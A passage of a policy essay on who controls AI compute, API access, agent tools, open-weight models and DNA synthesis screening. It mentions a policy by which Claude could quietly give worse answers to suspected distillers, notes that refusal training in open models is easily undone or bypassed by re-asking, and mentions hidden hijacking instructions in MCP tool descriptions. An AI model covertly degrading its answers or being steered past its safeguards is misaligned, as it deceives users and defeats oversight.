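| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and open-weight models. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research and other uses.

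### The forecast for 2028

In August 2026 Dylan Patel forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He expects them to take about 30 per cent of the capacity added in 2026 and 40 to 50 per cent of that added in 2027. His main reason is that they can outbid everyone else. A megawatt costs them $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

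His own figures allow a rough check. He estimates that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028 to an existing base of about 50, and that the two companies started with about 4. If they took 30, 45 and then 70 per cent of the new capacity, they would end 2028 with 84.5 of the world's 200 gigawatts, or 42 per cent.

Patel gets from there to a majority because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If each year's chips do twice as much work per watt as the previous year's, the two companies' share of the work rises to 58 per cent. But if the companies take only half of the capacity added in 2028, their share is 45 per cent. On these assumptions, the forecast comes true only if the two companies take at least 58 per cent of the capacity added worldwide that year.

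Patel sees obstacles to this. Buying 70 per cent of the new capacity would drive up its price, perhaps to $25 million or $50 million a megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might prefer to keep their chips. The companies would also earn less if regulators or their own safety rules kept them from releasing their best models, as happened several times in 2026.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest a somewhat later date. Epoch AI puts the two companies' share at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025 and, as a simple illustration, supposes that their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would then reach 47 per cent by the end of 2028 if it started at 20 per cent, but only 36 per cent if it started at 15. Epoch AI also doubts that this growth can last. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power only if total spending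 more than doubles each year from about $1 trillion.

SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres to investors and technology companies, so Patel gains when people believe that computing power will decide who dominates the economy. His business also gives him information that few outsiders have, and clients can cancel if a bad forecast loses them money. The direction of his forecast seems right, since Epoch AI has no such research to sell and also expects the two companies' share to grow fast, but the date is much less certain. The forecast concerns use rather than ownership, so two developers could run most of the world's AI chips in buildings owned by other companies, which could decline to renew the leases.

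### Cheaper training

Better methods and data keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, which could weaken the advantage of the largest companies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that were among the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

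An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $140 million to $210 million. A 100-megawatt data centre with 70,000 such chips could finish the work in six weeks, and all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could finish it in under two days. A Chinese developer of the size Patel describes could therefore manage a training run this large.

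The figure worries people who hope to limit dangerous AI by monitoring big data centres. California's law on frontier models, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that developers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models may have used more. Patel's limit for Mythos, 200 megawatts for two months, would allow roughly three times as many operations on H100 chips.

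The computing power needed to train a model to a given ability is falling, but estimates of the rate vary widely. An early study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that it fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. If a model first took 10²⁶ operations to train, matching it two years later would take a ninth as many at the slowest of these rates and one 3,600th at the fastest. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post objected that its result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of computing power to compensate for inefficient methods that later developers could easily improve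 on.

Lower costs distribute control only if other developers learn the methods. Some clearly do, because researchers publish papers and change employers. Patel thinks Chinese companies with a small fraction of Anthropic's computing power are not far behind it.

AI companies keep other methods secret. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have gained little by withholding methods its competitors already knew, though companies do have commercial reasons to exaggerate the value of their secrets. METR also estimated that Anthropic's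 models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If a company doesn't release its best model, its competitors can't use that model to help with their own research.

Discovering better methods also takes computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore treats progress in methods as partly a result of investment in chips. Some methods also favour large developers directly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over the design it replaced as models get larger. Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better methods, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI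 research.

Cheaper training mostly helps developers who trail the leaders. Many more developers can afford to match last year's best models, but the leaders can spend their savings on a better one. How widely this spreads control depends on how long the others take to catch up and whether last year's models are good enough for the job.

### Paid access and the withdrawal of two models

Most people and businesses use the best models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. The developer can observe those requests, charge for them, and close the customer's account.

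One widely circulated figure for the concentration of this market is that three providers handle 88 per cent of American companies' API use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, attributes it to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo surveyed about 500 business decision-makers in late 2025 and put Anthropic's share at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. These shares produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 0.28, which American officials would consider highly concentrated. One limit of the figure is that Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, the provider it ranked first.

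Brookings credits the second figure, that closed models account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, to researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech. That study, by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models. These developers are probably more willing than most to try alternatives, and the data exclude anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

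Switching providers can take only a few lines of code, but the application may then behave differently and need retesting. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered access to GPT-3.5, an older model. Customers who can manage the switch have several good alternatives, though the three leading providers are all American.

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the U.S. Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

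The order apparently came after Amazon reported that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and rents it computing power. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had shown the government the model before releasing it and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and the models returned the next day.

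Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. Export law traditionally covers transfers of technology, such as sending a design abroad, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending it to the mere use of a model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is a strained fit, and the category that would have covered a model's parameters belonged to the Biden-era rule the administration had cancelled. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

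The order also changed what companies could expect from a supposedly voluntary system. An executive order earlier that month had asked developers to let the government examine new models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the courts would have quickly blocked a mandatory permit that no law authorized. Export controls gave the government another way to stop a release. OpenAI later limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Four months after the June order, the government had still not published its rules.

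Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction on two Anthropic models was hard to sustain because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That is probably part of why it lasted less than three weeks. But a foreign company that switched to OpenAI or Google would still have been within reach of the department that imposed it. A single letter to Anthropic cut off both models for its customers around the world, whereas Nvidia chips already in China keep working when Washington tightens its rules.

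### The tools that agents use

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, also depend on connections that let them search databases, send messages or run other software. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic developed and later handed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. Anyone can set up a server that offers tools through it.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote MCP servers, and 76 responded. Cloudflare's network carried 65 of those 76, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.736. That is far higher than the HHI for web hosting in any of the 150 countries the Stanford team measured.

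That figure depends heavily on how Sohail chose the sample. Of the 76 servers, 56 came from the registry of one company, Smithery, which hosts them all under a single domain name. The other 20 came from the protocol's official registry. If all of Smithery's servers run on Cloudflare, as the shared name suggests, then 9 of the other 20 do too, and the index for those 20 is about 0.28. That is still high, but 20 servers are too few to describe an industry. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, so they may also be out of date.

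Smithery's gateway checks every connection, so the company can refuse any agent access to the tools it hosts. This protects the tools from strangers, but it also prevents people from inspecting them before signing up. Of the 76 servers, 63 required a login, so an outsider could not check their tool descriptions for hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. An agent's owner can avoid both companies by running a tool on her own computer, as the protocol's designers originally intended, unless the tool needs data that only someone else's server holds.

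## Whether open-weight models distribute control over AI

People who run an AI agent's tools at home usually still send each request to a model on a company's servers. With an open-weight model, they could run the model on their own machine too. Many people therefore see open-weight models as the remedy for concentration in the rest of the AI industry.

Open-weight models can distribute control widely only if anyone can download them, many people can afford to run them, they stay close to the best closed models, and having one gives its user power comparable to that of companies with far more computing power. Downloading them is easy, and the best are only months behind the best closed models. But running one of the leading open models is expensive, and the last condition is the most doubtful.

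### Downloading the weights

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model. According to the company's description, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most take up half a byte each, so the files total about 1.4 terabytes. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This would take about 31 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

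Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and sell copies of K3. According to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, it sets extra conditions for large businesses that sell access to models, and for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot therefore keeps some power over the biggest commercial users, which are also the easiest to find and sue.

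An open-weight model differs from open-source software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Users can retrain such a model for their own purposes, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what its developer trained it on.

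Hugging Face is a hub for open-weight models, and in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Nvidia promised to keep the site open and not to make developers use its chips. If Nvidia broke that promise, or a government ordered it to remove a model, people who already had copies could publish them elsewhere. An iPhone developer whose app Apple removes has far fewer alternatives, so Hugging Face is a much weaker chokepoint than an app store.

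### What it costs to run a leading model

K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which takes about 4 per cent of the calculation that using all of them would. The whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may need different parameters. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could barely hold K3. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for serving customers. Renting 64 H100s at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year.

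Paying by the token is much cheaper for most people. In October Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, at $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million generated. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Someone who sent two million tokens a day and received one million would pay $14 a day, or about $5,100 a year. If K3.1 Pro needs the same hardware as K3, an organisation would need 220 to 330 people using it this heavily before renting its own chips became cheaper. A university or government department could justify renting them, but hardly any individual could.

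Most people who use K3 therefore do so through a company, which can read their requests and close their accounts. They still gain bargaining power. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*, by a firm that sells access to many models, points out that companies hosting an open model have to compete on price in a way that the owner of a closed model does not. A customer can switch hosts and keep the same model, so her application should behave much as before. Competition doesn't stop every price rise, though. Mozilla records that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, raised its charge for generated tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

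Individuals can run smaller models themselves. Alpha Insights describes an enthusiast who, in January 2026, ran Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model produced 24 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Six months later, K3 was too big for the same two machines.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. According to Mozilla, by September 2026 the best model that fitted on one such chip scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on one server scored 10 points below. Home users can therefore run better models each year, but not the open models closest to the frontier.

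Open models have still become popular with developers. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. The estimate that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage came from the same service, so it is probably out of date. Mozilla's survey found that developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one. They named the cost of infrastructure most often as an obstacle.

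### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compares models using an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured.

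This method favours open models. Because test scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They give two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

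Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Closed models had a horizon 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the closed horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Growing by a factor of 1.74 at that rate takes

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 = 4.4 months

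The same formula shows why a lag in months can be misleading. If the closed horizon doubled every three months instead, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that closed models could handle tasks 2.8 times as long. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly guesses that K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but adds that "the months are denser now".

The lag also changes from week to week. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared release dates using an index designed to track progress over time. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed one released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

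In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on a single index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in a similar way. The horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, and if the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's longer comparison supports Dborin's caution, since it shows no sign that the gap is closing.

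The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. The Decoder reports that K3 beat every closed model on a test of building web pages, judged by people. On the hardest section of a mathematics test, it scored about 39 per cent, while some closed models scored close to 90. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the American government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4, an open model from the spring, eight months behind the US frontier overall. In computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in October.

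These estimates run from about three months to eight, a delay that matters far more in defending a network than in drafting letters.

### Distillation and the next release

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the American leaders, and they can keep up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. For example, a company that wants its model to repair faulty programs can send 100,000 of them to a stronger model, keep the repairs that work, and train its own model to produce them. Without the stronger model, its own model might need hundreds of attempts at a difficult program to find a repair worth learning from. Distillation lets the company skip most of that search because the stronger model's developer has already done it.

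Mowshowitz considers K3 "somewhat distilled". To the extent that open models rely on distillation, closed developers have some control over them, because they can look for and cut off customers who collect outputs on a large scale. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. He objects mainly that Anthropic thought the decision was its to make. The company reversed the policy after researchers complained.

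Open models also depend on developers willing to keep releasing them. If Moonshot and its rivals stopped, existing copies would keep working, but the lag would grow by a day each day. K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind by December 2027.

Companies that publish a model's weights have sometimes kept later models closed. In 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the leading closed models by Raschka's measure, but Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Chinese developers originally published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from California. A company that has won its customers needs these things less, and may prefer to charge for access.

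In a public speech in July 2026, the same week that K3 came out, President Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source, which gives Chinese developers another reason to keep releasing open-weight models. This makes a sudden end to Chinese releases less likely, but it also means that one government could do a great deal to stop them. If they did stop, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, would provide some alternative. Amazon earns money from renting out servers whichever model its customers run, so it can afford to give a model away.

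### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Soon after K3 appeared, reports circulated that American officials might ban companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a large group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. But they think closed models carry risks too, because a few closed models amount to "a small number of single points of failure". They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

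Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses the ban would cover. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, a danger that does not depend on whether the model is open.

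Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but also want the law to address unlawful copying from closed models, so the two sides differ mostly about which kinds of distillation to prohibit. They disagree more sharply about safety. The signatories believe that wide access helps defenders and makes safeguards easier to develop, whereas Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants to settle the question by testing.

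Mandatory tests would restore some control at release, since a government that can require a test can presumably also stop a model that fails. They would not affect copies already in circulation. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global, and so would need China's cooperation.

Each side's proposals suit its business. Nvidia and AMD, which signed the letter, sell the chips that open models run on, and other signatories rent out those chips or invest in start-ups that use open models. OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models and do not publish the weights, but they also signed the letter, which committed them to nothing. Anthropic, which did not sign, would benefit from limits on distillation and on Chinese competitors' chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that K3 and a rival open model can do much of the coding work that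 had raised Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year.

Washington decided against a ban, according to Mozilla. A ban would have controlled the law-abiding users of a model that nobody could withdraw.

### The same model on more machines

In August, Amodei wrote in an exchange with Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm had signed the letter, that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", because models improve as their developers use more computing power. In his view, open weights help a little but are far from sufficient, because they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, which would be roughly the same leading AI companies and perhaps some chip makers.

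Suppose one organisation runs K3 on 64 chips, and another has as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The second could run about 18,600 installations the size of the first. The extra capacity doesn't help someone who wants help with a single grant application. But if both organisations are searching for new drugs or software flaws, the second can try about 18,600 times as many possibilities with the same model.

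A small organisation can still afford some valuable results. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. More chips would have produced such attacks faster, but even a single attack can do harm.

A shortage of chips also favours those with more money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, running a model will become more expensive, even if the model itself is free.

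Amodei's argument is persuasive about the largest users, but it understates what open weights change for everyone else. Only Anthropic can decide who can use Claude, while any company with a few dozen suitable chips can offer K3. Dozens of hosts can therefore compete to provide a model a few months behind the best, and a customer refused by one can go to another. The remaining power lies at the lower layers, with cloud companies and chip makers, where there are fewer suppliers.

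He proposes regulation that constrains the leading companies and exempts smaller ones, citing California's law on frontier models, which exempts companies below $500 million. He argues that fair procedures can decentralize power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. This approach depends on governments following published rules, which the American government did not do when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

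Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, is more suspicious of centralized solutions. He wrote *All Watched Over* after a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but says the views are his own. Barak does not think AI has to concentrate power. He wants checks and balances, and writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", not even an AI system that everyone considers benevolent. He points out that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away more freedom than the danger warranted. He also warns that it may be impossible to reach a decentralized future by centralized means.

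Barak worries about America's weakness in open-weight models, but he does not explain how people with few chips would counterbalance those with many. Konwinski offers part of an answer by proposing a shared research organisation with its own large supply of computing power. Governments, charities and companies would fund it, and scientists could work there at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes having less money would push its researchers towards ideas the companies had overlooked.

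### What open weights put beyond recall

People who fear their own government need a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw more than they need the most capable one. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) draws on Gladstein's work at the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of activists to use AI. It describes a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because closed models generally require a credit card from a bank that the company trusts. Running an open model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

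Gladstein concedes that models that fit on a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need. A dissident with a good laptop can run a stronger model, but she would have to trust a host to run one like K3. She could choose a host in a country her government cannot pressure, which may be protection enough. The host would still see her requests, and a national internet shutdown would cut her off from it.

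The main ways of using a model leave different people in control.

| Question | Closed model from its developer | Open model from a host | Open model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the requests? | The developer | The host | Only the owner |
| Who can end access? | The developer, or a government with power over it | The host, though the user can move to another | Only someone who can reach the machine |
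| Who can change the model? | The developer | The host, though the user can move to another | The owner |
| Who is paid for its use? | The developer | The host, and sometimes the developer | Suppliers of chips and electricity |
| Who decides whether a better version appears? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer can no longer monitor all use, ban people, repair safeguards as others find ways round them, or withdraw the model. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI did not need to do so when DeepSeek V4 refused some of its tests, because asking again a few times was enough.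 The permanence of release also helps honest users, who can build on a model knowing that its developer cannot alter or discontinue it.

Developers still decide what goes into a model before they release its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. Stripping out a model's refusals does not give a user skills the model never learned. The user would need suitable data, expertise and computing power to add them.

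Governments also keep some power over open models. The American government could try to stop people using K3 by ordering hosts and cloud companies in the United States to stop running it. This would affect far more users than the few who own enough chips to run it themselves. The government would have to send many letters, whereas one was enough to have Anthropic's models withdrawn. Hosts abroad could keep running K3, as could anyone with a copy and a capable machine. If a dissident used a smaller model on her laptop, the police would have to find the laptop to stop her. They could then read everything she had asked the model if she had not encrypted the laptop.

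## Central suppliers and spreading skills in biotechnology

A biologist with an open-weight model on her laptop can design a new gene without anyone else knowing. To test it, she needs the physical gene, which she will usually buy from a company that can refuse the order. Biotechnology therefore has a hub where designs become physical material. Meanwhile, cheaper equipment and better software are helping more people use that material.

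### Ordering custom DNA

DNA stores instructions as a sequence of four types of chemical unit, called bases. A biologist who wants bacteria to make an enzyme that breaks down plastic can upload a sequence of about 1,500 bases to a supplier's website, pay roughly $100, and receive the DNA by post a week or two later. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy guide from an American think tank, puts the typical price of a gene at $70 to $210.

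DNA suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff confirm that the customer exists and has a legitimate use for it. If the software finds a match, the supplier usually asks questions first, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order something that would be alarming from an unknown buyer. Unlike a web host, a DNA supplier can decide whether to fill an order before it ships anything.

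The guide's authors assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, including sales of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthesis. A supplier can tell almost nothing from an order for pipettes about how they will be used. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in this conclusion. But RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* also treats synthesis as a critical point of control.

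Screening also creates a privacy risk for honest customers. A drug company's orders can reveal what it is developing, and suppliers may keep the records for years. Some screening software reduces this risk by encrypting a sequence before comparing it with the list.

### How many suppliers screen

About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. Among American think tanks, IFP calls this market concentrated, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) calls it competitive and fragmented. If all 200 companies were the same size, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, would be only 0.005, but they differ greatly in size. For screening, the companies' location may matter more than their market shares, because Chinese, American and EU rules could together cover about 70 per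 cent of them.

Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2017 the consortium estimated its members had 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. That estimate is old, and capacity is a weaker guide to safety than the number of firms that screen, because a dangerous buyer needs only one willing supplier, which could be small.

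Screening costs a supplier money, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. In one study that IFP cites, checking a customer by hand cost $14.04, about a fifth of the price of a $70 gene. With AI help, the check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. The software for checking sequences is already free. Cost is therefore becoming a weaker reason not to screen, but a supplier that skips the checks still saves money and is unlikely to suffer for it.

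IFP wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If a buyer chose a supplier at random and those two figures applied independently, screening would stop 72 per cent of first attempts. If refusals had no consequences, buyers could weaken this protection by trying again, so much of the benefit depends on reporting suspicious buyers to the police.

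The guide also relies on deterrence. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a professional thief steals many cars, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up, whereas someone planning a single attack may place far fewer orders.

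### American, British and European rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that will also test the suppliers. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and a researcher's institution can lose its funding for violations.

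The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The policy also gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing funding for it.

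American rules can affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases, and think domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. The November policy will probably affect fewer orders because it covers only part of American demand.

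Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. Under it, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. By August 2026, ministers were considering a legal requirement, The Star reported in *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

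The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. China has no national mandate, though its largest suppliers belong to the consortium.

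*Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites RAND's estimate that mandatory screening in the Union would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million from voluntary measures. Both figures depend heavily on how likely a man-made pandemic is, which nobody can measure well. Comparing the two policies is more useful than either figure alone, because both estimates rest on the same assumptions about that risk.

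Mandatory screening could create new hubs. Large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, although AEI thinks cheap tools and flexible standards would keep them from taking over the market. Small suppliers can also hire outside screening companies, nearly all of which are American. If most of the world's suppliers relied on a few of these companies, the American government would gain influence over DNA orders between two foreign countries, much as it did over bank messages.

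### The falling cost of reading and writing DNA

The cost of reading DNA, or sequencing, has fallen far faster than the cost of writing it. America's National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a roughly 190,000-fold fall. A hospital can now routinely sequence samples from an outbreak.

The cost of writing DNA also fell a great deal, but from a lower starting point. According to IFP, researchers spent $300,000 in 2002 to build the genome of a small virus, and the same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000. That is an average fall of about a fifth each year over 24 years. The comparison may exaggerate the change, because the first figure is for a pioneering research project and the second is only for materials bought from a catalogue.

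The fall has also been uneven. Large suppliers were already selling genes for less than ten cents a base in the late 2010s, and a typical order today still costs about seven cents a base. A biology project would still cost money even if the DNA were free. The gene for the plastic-eating enzyme costs $100, but the biologist may spend months finding out why her bacteria will not produce the enzyme, and her salary soon comes to many times the price of the gene.

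### Desktop machines, shared laboratories and design software

A desktop synthesizer lets a laboratory print DNA in-house instead of ordering it from a company and waiting days for delivery. Few laboratories have one so far, and the machines mostly make short pieces, but IFP expects them to make longer sequences and become more common.

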